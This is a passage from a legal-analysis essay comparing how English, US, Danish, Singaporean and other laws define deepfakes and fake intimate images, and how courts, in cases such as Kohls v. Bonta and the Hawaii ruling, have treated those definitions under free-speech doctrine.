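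One way to leave out minor edits is to cover only depictions of things that never happened. Minnesota's definition requires speech or conduct in which the person "did not in fact engage", so brightening a real photograph of a handshake doesn't turn it into a deepfake. California's 2019 election law instead applied if the edited recording would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of the content than the original would. That wording covers the slowed speech better than Minnesota's does, because the candidate did say the words but the edit makes him sound drunk. California's later election ban, which a judge struck down, also excluded minor changes and gave changes to brightness, contrast and background noise as examples.

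England's offence of creating a fake intimate image has a more exact rule. Under section 66E(4), which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added, modifying a photograph of a woman doesn't count as creating a purported intimate image if the result still appears to show her and doesn't appear to show an extra person or intimate content that was missing from the original.

Suppose a man photographs his wife, with her consent, on a private terrace. She is wearing only bikini bottoms, and a friend is beside her. He then makes three edits to the photograph without asking her.

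- He crops the picture to remove the friend. The new version shows nothing intimate that the original didn't, and nobody new, so he hasn't committed the creation offence.
- He turns it black and white and evens out her skin tone. The result is the same, even if his phone used AI to do it.
- He runs it through a nudification tool, which replaces the bikini bottoms with bare skin. The picture now appears to show a part of her body that the original didn't, so the exclusion no longer protects him, even though she was already partly undressed.

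The rule depends on what the edit reveals, not on the type of edit. If he had changed only the colour of the bikini bottoms to match her skin, so that she seemed to be naked, he would have lost the exclusion, even though he had recoloured just a few square centimetres. Cropping could have the same effect if it made an innocent embrace look like a sexual act. This rule is better than the AI Act's undefined exception for "standard editing", or any test based on how much of the picture has changed.

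The exclusion has odd results in some cases. Adding a fully dressed neighbour to the background of the terrace picture takes the edit outside the exclusion, because he wasn't in the original. Moving the wife from the terrace to her office keeps it within the exclusion, although she might mind that far more. The man could also paste bruises onto her or write insults across her body without creating a purported intimate image. He would still commit the sharing offence if he posted any of these pictures without her consent, because the exclusion applies only to creating an image or requesting its creation.

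For these offences, English law treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed if only underwear covers them. A defendant who nudified a real picture of a woman in her underwear might therefore argue that the original already showed her "exposed", so the fake added nothing new. A court would probably reject this, because the original didn't show the bare skin that the fake appears to show. But Parliament could have prevented the argument by referring to any increase in exposure.

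### Degrading pictures that are not legally intimate

A definition based on intimacy can leave out edits that put someone in swimwear. English law covers a fake that puts a woman in underwear or in a wet shirt through which her breasts are visible, but it doesn't mention swimwear. An edit that replaces a woman's work clothes with a bikini therefore probably doesn't produce an intimate image, unless the pose or the activity is sexual. Many of the requests that users sent to Grok were for this kind of edit.

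US federal law is narrower. Its definition of an intimate depiction requires uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, sexual fluids on or from a person's body, or sexually explicit conduct. Even a realistic fake picture of a woman in her underwear isn't enough.

A sensible reason for leaving swimwear out is that people publish bikini pictures of themselves and newspapers print them, so a general rule that such pictures are intimate would be absurd. A fake bikini picture is wrong because somebody undressed the woman in it without her permission, which doesn't happen in a real holiday photograph. A law that treats real and fabricated images alike can't easily make that distinction, which is a point in favour of defining fakes separately.

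Parliament has legislated against one kind of degrading picture by describing it specifically. Some men ejaculate onto a photograph of a woman they know, photograph the result and share it. The original may be an ordinary portrait in which she is fully dressed, so the picture doesn't show her in an intimate state. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 66AA to the Sexual Offences Act, making it a separate offence to share a "semen-defaced image" of another person without consent. As of July 2026 the government had not set a date for the offence to take effect.

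The new offence doesn't depend on the technology used. It applies if the photograph shows or "appears to show" the woman, and if semen is on it or appears to be. A man who shares a photograph with the effect added in an image editor therefore commits the same offence as one who shares a defaced print. Like the basic offence of sharing an intimate image, it requires no proof of motive and has a defence of reasonable excuse. It covers only sharing, so a man who defaces a photograph and keeps it to himself hasn't committed it.

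Laws drafted this way tell people clearly what is illegal, but legislators have to describe each form of abuse after it has become common. The obvious alternative, a general offence of sharing "degrading" pictures, would be much worse. It could cover political cartoons that degrade their subjects, such as those showing a prime minister in swimming trunks, which cartoonists have drawn for generations.

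A narrower option would be to cover any realistic alteration that appears to remove clothes a person was wearing in the original. It would cover the fake bikini picture but not real ones, and a court could apply it by comparing the two images, as it already has to do under section 66E(4). But this comparison requires an original, and a picture of a woman in a bikini generated from a dozen ordinary portraits has no single original.

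### Lookalikes and soundalikes

Human imitators are the hardest case for a law that applies regardless of method. A lookalike can lose the candidate for mayor as many votes as an AI fake can, but the actor is using his own face. He can't help the resemblance, and he has as much right as anyone to appear on film.

American courts have faced the problem in advertising. In 1983 the fashion company Christian Dior ran an advertisement showing an imaginary wedding. One of the guests was Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked remarkably like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis and worked for a lookalike agency. New York law forbade advertisers to use a person's "portrait or picture" without consent. Dior argued that it had used a picture of Reynolds, who had consented.

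In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York judge ruled for Onassis and stopped the advertisement, which featured a lookalike named Reynolds. He held that a picture that gives the impression of being Onassis can count as her picture, even if another woman posed for it. Reynolds could still appear as a double at parties, on television and in plays, but not in advertisements that were likely to mislead people.

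*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) extended this kind of protection to voices. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, so copyright did not prevent the imitation.

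California's statute on voices and likenesses didn't cover Midler's claim, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The federal appeals court let her sue under judge-made law instead. It limited the claim to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later ordered the agency to pay her $400,000.

In *White v. Samsung* (1992) the same court went much further. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery, standing beside a board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Everyone understood it as a joke about Vanna White, the show's hostess. The court agreed that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under the statute. But because Samsung had evoked her identity, the court let her claim under judge-made law go to a jury, and she won $403,000.

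Judge Arthur Alarcón, who dissented on this point, wrote that no reasonable juror "could confuse a metal robot with Vanna White". Judge Alex Kozinski later objected that the ruling made it unlawful for advertisers even to remind people of a celebrity. They were right to object, because a law that protects identity without a realism test can cover a depiction that resembles nobody.

All three cases concerned advertising, so they are poor models for a criminal offence or an election law, but they show that courts can deal with human imitators without banning imitation. In Onassis and Midler, the courts distinguished looking or sounding like someone from using the resemblance to exploit that person's identity. The campaign worker does something similar to the latter when she captions the lookalike clip as footage of the candidate. The wrong is in her caption rather than the actor's resemblance,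 and the same recording might be an acceptable sketch if it were captioned honestly.

That reasoning creates a problem for the English sharing offence. Suppose an adult performer happens to look like a famous actress and posts nude pictures of herself under her own name. The offence could cover her pictures because they appear to show the actress, but nobody would want to convict her. The natural answer is that the pictures don't appear to show the actress once people read the performer's name in the caption, but then a man who posts a fake of the actress captioned "fake" will argue that his caption should count too. A court could avoid this by ignoring captions in both cases and giving the performer the defence of reasonable excuse. That reaches the right results, although she would have to prove the excuse.

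### Minnesota, Tennessee and Denmark

Minnesota avoids these difficulties by leaving out human imitators. Its deepfake definitions cover a depiction only if making it depended substantially on "technical means", rather than on another person's ability to "physically or verbally impersonate" the victim. Impressionists and lookalikes therefore don't need an exemption for satire, but the law also doesn't cover the campaign worker's clip, which is as deceptive as any AI fake.

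The definition is also hard to apply when a video combines software with impersonation. The best-known Tom Cruise deepfakes, from 2021, put Cruise's face onto Miles Fisher, an actor who already resembled him and copied his voice and gestures. A jury would have to decide whether the software's share was substantial.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, by contrast, covers a voice whether the sound contains "the actual voice or a simulation of the voice", and it doesn't limit how somebody produces the simulation. On its face, that includes a recording by a human mimic. Midler's claim was confined to advertising, but the Act also covers people who knowingly make a voice available to the public without permission. Its exceptions for comment, satire and parody protect a comedian doing an impression, but they offer less protection to a tribute singer who releases sincere recordings in Elvis Presley's style.

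Such a singer could point to federal copyright law, which lets people make new recordings that imitate the sound of old ones. A court might hold that the state can't forbid what federal law permits, or that copyright in a recording and rights in a voice are separate matters. A law aimed at AI clones has therefore left human singers unsure whether they may imitate other singers, which is the kind of expansion Ohm warned about.

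Denmark has chosen a middle position but has not yet made it law. Most parties in parliament agreed in June 2025 to protect people against realistic digital imitations. The government drafted a law to apply from July 2026 but missed that date. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). By early December there had been no report that parliament had passed it.

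The 2025 *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would forbid making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements, available to the public without consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death and would cover foreigners. Abbas and colleagues describe the proposal as the first deepfake law that would give people exclusive control over their features and voice as intellectual property. They count only national laws, so Tennessee's earlier state law doesn't contradict this.

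Under the Danish Ministry of Culture's test, an imitation is realistic if people are likely to confuse it with a real depiction of the person. A face with discreet fangs or elven ears might still cause confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes would probably prevent it. The law would not cover a digitally generated portrait drawing, since nobody would take it for reality. It also generally would not cover an imitation that is clearly labelled as one.

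The draft covers more than AI. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, a legal publisher, "digitally generated" means anything made by technological means, which is broader than the AI Act's definition. A Photoshop composite would qualify. The actor filmed on a phone probably wouldn't, because the camera records his imitation digitally but doesn't generate it. The Copyright Office's definition of a digital replica has much the same limit.

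The draft is milder than the criminal laws discussed so far. It carries no penalty, but victims could claim compensation without proving that anyone acted deliberately. Its main purpose is to get imitations removed. It would make unauthorised imitations illegal content, so people could report them to platforms through the EU's existing procedure, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission sent Denmark comments on the draft in February 2026, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) from the Commission's IP Helpdesk.

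Satire would remain lawful unless it amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps this exception. Stampe admits the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone once turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told B.T. that such a video might be labelled "satire" at the end or appear on a satirical page, but that seeing her own face manipulated was still deeply intrusive.

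Her example is a problem for any test based on confusion. A label at the end of a video is hardly clear, because viewers who stop watching early never see it. But with a clear label, the video would probably have been lawful under the draft and just as unpleasant for her. The test mainly protects the public from being misled, and does less for people who are upset to see themselves used.

### The five test cases under four laws

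The original test cases include political clips, which none of the sexual offences would cover. For a fair comparison, suppose that each case is a sexual depiction that someone publishes online without the victim's consent. The campaign worker films the consenting actor having sex and posts the video as footage of the candidate. The slowed clip is a genuine recording of the candidate having sex in private, and the slowing makes him seem drunk. The other three cases are unchanged.

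The table assumes that prosecutors can prove the remaining elements, such as harm under the Italian and federal laws. The last column uses the definition in Minnesota's law on sexual deepfakes.

| | Section 66B (England) | Article 612-quater (Italy) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Minnesota's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI face swap | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Photoshop composite | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
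| Lookalike actor | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Real footage slowed down | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Realistic drawing | Doubtful | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Italy's offence covers only the face swap, because nobody used AI in the other cases. Italy's older offence on intimate images would probably cover the slowed recording, since the candidate meant the original to stay private.

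The English offence probably covers the lookalike because the recording "appears to show" the candidate. The government's circular supports that reading with its example of an identical twin, but it doesn't bind the courts. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a prosecutor could argue that a phone is a "technological means" and that the clip looks exactly like an authentic one. However, an identifiable individual must be someone "who appears in whole or in part" in the depiction, and the person who appears in this one is the actor. That objection can't rule out liability for every fake, since a wholly generated image doesn't contain the victim's body either, but it is stronger here because the clip shows a real and different person. A court would also hesitate to call an unedited recording a forgery.

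The federal Act probably covers the slowed footage, either as an authentic image or as a forgery. The offence for authentic images fits because the candidate expected privacy when he had sex at home and the recording still shows him. If the defence argues that slowing the clip made it inauthentic, the definition of a forgery includes altered versions of authentic depictions. However, if viewers would notice the slowing, the clip might not be "indistinguishable" from a real one. Minnesota's definition of a deepfake requires conduct that never took place, and the candidate did have sex, though without slurring his words. The state's separate law against sharing real private sexual images suits the case better.

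The drawing is the only seriously doubtful case in the English column. Whether it appears to be a photograph depends on whether the viewer enlarges it, and Parliament didn't specify how closely the viewer has to look. If the artist posted it at a size at which most people mistook it for a photograph, a prosecutor could reasonably argue that the law covers it. A court that found the wording ambiguous should decide for the artist.

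Under the federal Act, the artist has two good arguments. She drew the picture in pencil and used technology only to copy it, and a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would notice that it was a drawing. Minnesota's express exclusion doesn't help her, because drawing isn't impersonation. But the picture depended much more on her hand than on the scanner, and Minnesota's law would cover it only if it could pass for an authentic depiction of the actress.

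## What each kind of definition does to lawful speech

A law covering every realistic depiction made without consent may violate the US Constitution because it is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, such as satire, along with speech it may lawfully forbid. A law limited to AI-generated depictions may be under-inclusive. Because it allows equally deceptive fakes made without AI, a court may doubt that the state is really trying to stop deception, which can count against the law.

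American judges have mostly decided the leading cases on grounds other than these doctrines, and it has mattered surprisingly little whether a law covered only AI or digital technology in general. Together, the doctrines still seem to leave legislators without a safe definition.

### How American courts test a speech law

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely by being false. States can punish defamation and fraud, but typically only with proof that the lie harmed somebody or benefited the liar. A state therefore can't ban a fake picture of a candidate just because it is fake.

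Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its subject or message. They presume that the law is unconstitutional, and the state has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The law normally fails if the state could have achieved its aim by enforcing an existing law or by correcting false speech in public.

Courts still have to look at what a picture shows even when a law covers only AI-generated images. Election deepfake laws, for example, ban AI pictures of a candidate only if they show something false.

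Overbreadth is a separate ground for striking down a law. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court strikes down the whole law only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones.

Courts usually consider under-inclusiveness as part of strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's own expert had found similar effects from cartoons, which the law didn't restrict. An AI-only election law is open to much the same objection, since Barari and colleagues found that a deepfake video deceived no more people than text did. A law covering all realistic depictions is open to it too, because it doesn't cover written lies either.

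A law that restricts speech can be constitutional even if it covers only part of a problem. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, although their committees could still ask. The Court accepted that a state may begin with the most pressing part of a problem. Supporters of an AI-only law could rely on that ruling. Their case would be stronger for sexual images, which Grok showed AI can produce at scale, than for elections, where cheapfakes were still more common than AI fakes in 2024.

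### Images with no real victim

The most important precedent on fabricated images is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 1996, Congress had extended the federal ban on child pornography to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The new definition mentioned computer-generated images but covered pictures of every kind.

The Supreme Court struck this part down as overbroad. It pointed out that the wording could cover a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene, or a film in which adult actors played teenage lovers. The Court had allowed bans on child pornography since 1982 because making it abuses a real child, and an image made without a child involves no such abuse.

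The government also argued that computer images were becoming so realistic that prosecutors might be unable to prove a picture showed a real child. The Court replied that this argument "turns the First Amendment upside down", because a state can't ban protected speech to make unprotected speech easier to prosecute. Under that reasoning, easier proof may be a benefit of putting real and fabricated images in a single offence, but an American legislature would also need an independent reason to punish the fakes.

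A fake sexual image of an identifiable person has a real victim. The 1996 law separately covered innocent pictures of real children that had been altered to look sexual. Nobody challenged that clause in the 2002 case, and the Court observed that such images affect the interests of real children. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions over these images. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had pasted girls' faces onto the bodies of adult women. The girls had not taken part in anything sexual, but the court held that the pictures harmed them because people could recognise them.

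The words "appears to be" therefore don't by themselves make a law unconstitutional if the person depicted is real and identifiable. But the child cases can't settle the question for adults, because child pornography has no constitutional protection, while sexual images of adults are protected unless they are legally obscene. A state has to justify restricting non-obscene images of adults in some other way.

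Unlike the "appears to be" clause, RAINN's model text requires an identifiable victim. But without a realism test it would still be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because it covers drawings similar to the painting that worried the Supreme Court.

### Rulings that upheld intimate-image laws

State supreme courts have generally upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, as in Vermont (*State v. VanBuren*, 2019), Illinois (*People v. Austin*, 2019), Minnesota (*State v. Casillas*, 2020) and Indiana (*State v. Katz*, 2022).

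Vermont's court applied strict scrutiny and relied on the law's many limits. The law applied only if the person in the image was identifiable, was nude or engaged in sexual conduct, and had not consented. The person sharing the image also had to intend harm, and the disclosure had to be one that would harm a reasonable person. The law exempted images taken in public and matters of public concern.

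The courts disagreed about how much of this was necessary. The Illinois and Minnesota laws didn't require intent to harm, and the courts upheld both. The Illinois court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because it saw the law as a privacy protection that depended on consent.

These rulings only partly support laws on fakes. In the Vermont case, a woman had sent nude pictures to a man, and another woman got into his account and posted them. The court upheld the law but dismissed the charge, because prosecutors hadn't shown that the sender could reasonably expect him to keep the pictures private. A fake nude made from public portraits discloses no private fact, so a state can't rely on that kind of privacy to defend a law on fakes.

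It can still rely on consent and on the narrow subject matter, and it can argue that less restrictive measures wouldn't work. A campaign can answer a fake speech by publishing what the candidate really said, but saying that a nude is fake doesn't undo the injury to the woman it depicts. The participants in Kugler and Pace's survey would probably agree, since they thought pornographic deepfakes were just as wrong when labelled.

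The best counterargument comes from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* had published a parody advertisement in which the well-known minister Jerry Falwell seemed to describe drunken sex with his mother. The Supreme Court protected the magazine because nobody could reasonably have taken the parody as fact. By the same reasoning, an artist might claim protection for a plainly labelled sexual fake of a president that made a political point.

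An exception for matters of public concern would give that artist some protection, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act includes such an exception for images of adults. The English sharing offence relies on a general defence of reasonable excuse, which an American judge might find too uncertain.

A law limited to AI-generated images can still be challenged in court. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that in October an appeals court temporarily blocked the state's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged. The temporary order doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

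### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which a clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so, and Musk's post got more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. In September he signed a law, AB 2839, and Kohls sued the same day.

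The law applied to election content that was "digitally created or modified" and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It banned knowingly distributing such content with malice if it showed a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received the content could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label in letters as large as the largest other text on the screen.

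The court came closest to criticising the law's broad wording about technology when it first blocked most of the law. Judge John Mendez wrote in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024) that "almost any digitally altered content" could be considered harmful if the decision were left to an arbitrary person on the internet. His example was an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout, which someone might say undermined confidence in an election. An AI-only law would also have covered that estimate, so even this passage was mainly about the vague standard of harm and the number of people who could invoke it.

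Mendez struck the law down permanently in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) accepts that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but finds that the law went about it in the wrong way:

- It punished fakes that harmed a candidate and ignored those that helped, which made it biased between viewpoints.
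- It treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers.
- It required only a likelihood of harm, and let people sue who hadn't suffered any.
- Its compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke".
- It was too vague. California's own lawyer wouldn't say whether the law covered the Harris video.

None of these objections depends on the breadth of "digitally created or modified". Mendez's complaint that the law captured "even constitutional deepfakes" is about covering protected speech, whichever tool produced it. He discussed under-inclusiveness only when California asked him to save parts of the law, replying that a labelling rule for satire alone would leave more harmful kinds of deception unlabelled.

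Mendez also thought California had less restrictive options, including defamation suits, fact-checking and public education. The state's expert had warned that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for the government to answer. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowdsourced fact-checks were already working on a large scale, and Mendez found that California hadn't shown they would fail.

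He may have been too confident about existing law, at least. A defamation suit is unlikely to finish before polling day. Criminal law can fail too, as it did after robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the 2024 primary. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) reports that prosecutors charged the man responsible with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. He did face a $6 million federal fine under caller identification rules, which apply regardless of how the voice is made.

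The 2025 order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. California appealed that September, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The arguments the page describes concern a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez also struck down that law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (August 2025).

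### Hawaii's undefined "digital technology"

The definition of the technology mattered more in Hawaii. The state's 2024 law, Act 191, covered election advertisements made with generative adversarial networks, AI or "digital technology". It applied from February of each election year until the general election. Distributing a deceptive fake was a crime if the distributor recklessly disregarded the risk that it would harm a candidate's prospects or change how people voted.

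The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, challenged the law together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Governor Josh Green. One would have shown him holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law in January 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the law's wording about technology as one of three reasons for finding it overbroad. The legislature had defined "artificial intelligence" but not "digital technology", and Park agreed with the plaintiffs that the undefined phrase could cover any alteration of an image, "no matter how minor". Her other reasons were that the law applied to private messages, even to a single recipient, and defined an advertisement very broadly.

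Park's point about minor alterations is less convincing than it looks because Act 191 also required the picture to show conduct that never took place and to make a reasonable viewer believe that it had. Those requirements already excluded most ordinary editing, as in Minnesota.

The law would probably have failed even without that phrase, because Park separately found that it didn't survive strict scrutiny. As in California, the state hadn't shown that education, rebuttal and existing laws would be less effective. She noted the plaintiffs' example of an election fraud statute that already forbids knowingly publishing false information about when and where to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. Such a statute could cover a fake like the Irish bulletin in which Catherine Connolly seemed to leave the presidential race, whether or not it was made with AI.

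The plaintiffs' expert also argued that written misinformation can be as convincing as deepfakes and spread as fast. If a court accepts this argument, the case for any special law on deepfakes is weaker, including one that covers every realistic depiction. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

Montana's disclaimer law focused on AI, but a federal judge still ruled against it in September 2026, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

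### Minnesota's undecided case

Minnesota's election law is still in force. Kohls also challenged that law, along with Mary Franson, a state representative who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, refused to block the law while the case continued, but it didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

The definition's realism requirement, not its wording about technology, decided whether Kohls could challenge Minnesota's law. The law covers only depictions "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), which reproduces much of the opinion, the judges held that Kohls's videos weren't deepfakes under this test because he labelled them as parody. The law therefore didn't threaten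 him, so he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue.

Franson did have standing because she had shared the video without a label. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court held that this delay justified refusing her request.

Kohls's lawyers asked the court to reconsider. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the definition depends only on how realistic the video is and makes no exception for a label outside the video. The word "parody" appeared in the title of his post, so the label disappeared when other people shared the video. The court denied the request.

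In Hawaii, Park had disagreed with the state's argument that nobody could reasonably believe satire, pointing out that readers and fact-checkers had repeatedly mistaken the Babylon Bee's articles for news. Her view better reflects how people read online, but the Eighth Circuit's gives satirists more protection from prosecution. A satirist in Minnesota now has a good defence if the joke is clearly labelled, but people who share it may not.

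X Corp., which runs the social network X, has brought its own challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law. In December 2025, a federal judge refused to rule in the company's favour because it hadn't shown standing (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that the law requires an intention to injure a candidate or influence an election, and that X had no evidence it had ever distributed deepfakes for that purpose. The intent requirement therefore also limited who could challenge the law.

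X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the court is holding Kohls and Franson's case so it can possibly coordinate the two challenges. Nobody yet knows whether the law will survive a ruling on free speech.

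### Texas and Singapore

Texas's 2019 election law is narrow even though its definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on the tool used to make the video. As Larkin quotes it, the law defines a deepfake as "a video, created with the intent to deceive", that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. It applies only in the last 30 days before an election, and only to people who intend to injure a candidate or influence the result.

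Texas limited its law by medium and purpose instead of by technology. The law covers footage of a lookalike taking a bribe, even if no software altered it. But it wouldn't cover a convincing still photograph, or a robocall like the one in Biden's voice.

Those limits may not save it. In 2024 the state's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring provision that made it a crime to misrepresent who had sent a campaign message. That provision required the same intention to injure a candidate or influence the result, and it didn't mention technology.

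Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2024 that covers online election advertising generated or manipulated by any digital means, including ordinary photo editing and splicing. It applies from the formal start of an election until polls close. It bans only depictions that falsely show a candidate saying or doing something and are realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe. It also bans fakes that flatter a candidate, so it avoids the viewpoint bias that Mendez found in California's law.

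The next table applies three election laws to political versions of the test cases. It assumes that each fake appears online shortly before the vote and that prosecutors can prove any intent the law requires. The composite is a still picture of the candidate taking the bribe. Wisconsin's law, which requires a label, applies only to content made with generative AI.

| | Texas | Singapore | Wisconsin |
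|---|---|---|---|
| AI face swap of the candidate | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Photoshop composite | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Lookalike actor filmed on a phone | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Real speech slowed down | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not covered |

The slowed speech is doubtful in Texas and Singapore because the candidate did say every word, and only the impression of drunkenness is false.

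Singapore's definition is about as broad as California's, but Singapore's courts don't apply American strict scrutiny, and its constitution gives parliament much more power to restrict speech. An official can order platforms to remove prohibited content, and a platform that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Critics have reason to worry about giving officials such power during an election. Limiting the law to AI-generated depictions would do little to reduce that power, because officials would still decide which depictions were false.

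### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right to control realistic replicas of their voice and appearance. The version introduced in April 2025 defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" readily identifiable as a particular individual. The definition applies only if the person did not actually perform or appear in the work, or if the fundamental character of a real performance was materially altered.

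The bill's definition doesn't require AI, though its supporters talk mainly about AI. A convincing Photoshop composite would probably qualify, although a defendant could argue that a picture edited by hand isn't "computer-generated". A human impressionist or lookalike wouldn't qualify, so the definition protects these performers better than Tennessee's ELVIS Act does.

The 2025 text excludes news reports, documentaries, historical and biographical works, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit. A documentary also loses protection if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. The 2021 film *Roadrunner* used a clone of the chef Anthony Bourdain's voice to read words he had written, without telling viewers. A film-maker who did the same under this bill could face an expensive dispute over whether the exclusion applied.

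The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), it had 15 co-sponsors, seven Democrats and eight Republicans. Senator Chris Coons, its main sponsor, called it a "real compromise" and said that everyone should have the right to decide how others use their voice and likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures supporting it. TikTok and YouTube, which would have to help enforce the bill, also back it.

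The supporters have a serious argument that a performer whose voice anyone can copy may lose work to the copy, and that defamation law doesn't help if the copy doesn't harm the performer's reputation. They can also cite *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act. But that case was about a performer's livelihood, so it gives less support to a right that also covers non-performers and uses that don't compete with anyone.

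Four senators on the committee raised concerns, mostly about free speech: the Democrat Alex Padilla and the Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt. Lee warned against a law that would "inadvertently chill free speech". Padilla thought the revised text was much better, but wanted the duties on music services, game developers and platforms of different sizes tailored more carefully.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful material. Platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to remove replicas could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. A platform has much less to lose by removing a lawful parody, so it will often be cheaper to remove anything doubtful. The bill lets people contest mistaken removals, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't, but NetChoice calls that system unworkable for creators.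 Even if it works, a political joke may no longer be relevant by the time the platform restores it.

The committee also adopted an amendment that limits liability when a replica resembles an ordinary person by coincidence. This is a real risk with image generators, but painters can also invent a face that happens to look like somebody, so a law on likenesses needs some protection of this kind whatever tools it covers.

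The committee vote allowed the bill to move to the full Senate, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

### What limits the laws that survive

The laws that failed would still have covered the disputed speech if they had been limited to AI. If Hawaii had deleted "digital technology" and kept "artificial intelligence", Park would have had one fewer reason to call the law overbroad, but it would still have covered O'Brien's pictures of the governor and failed strict scrutiny. California's AB 2839 would still have covered Kohls's video because he cloned Harris's voice with AI.

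Mendez's suggested changes would have made much more difference. He thought California could limit its law to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or to falsehoods that actually interfere with voters. It could also allow only candidates who had suffered real harm to sue. None of these limits depends on technology, and each would leave most political satire alone.

Courts also upheld the state laws on real intimate images because each covers only a narrow kind of picture of an identifiable person, shared without consent. These limits don't depend on the tool used to make the picture. A law on fakes that used the same limits, and added a realism test and an exception for matters of public concern, would have a good chance of surviving in court even if it covered Photoshop composites. However, courts have had few chances to decide this question for images of adults.

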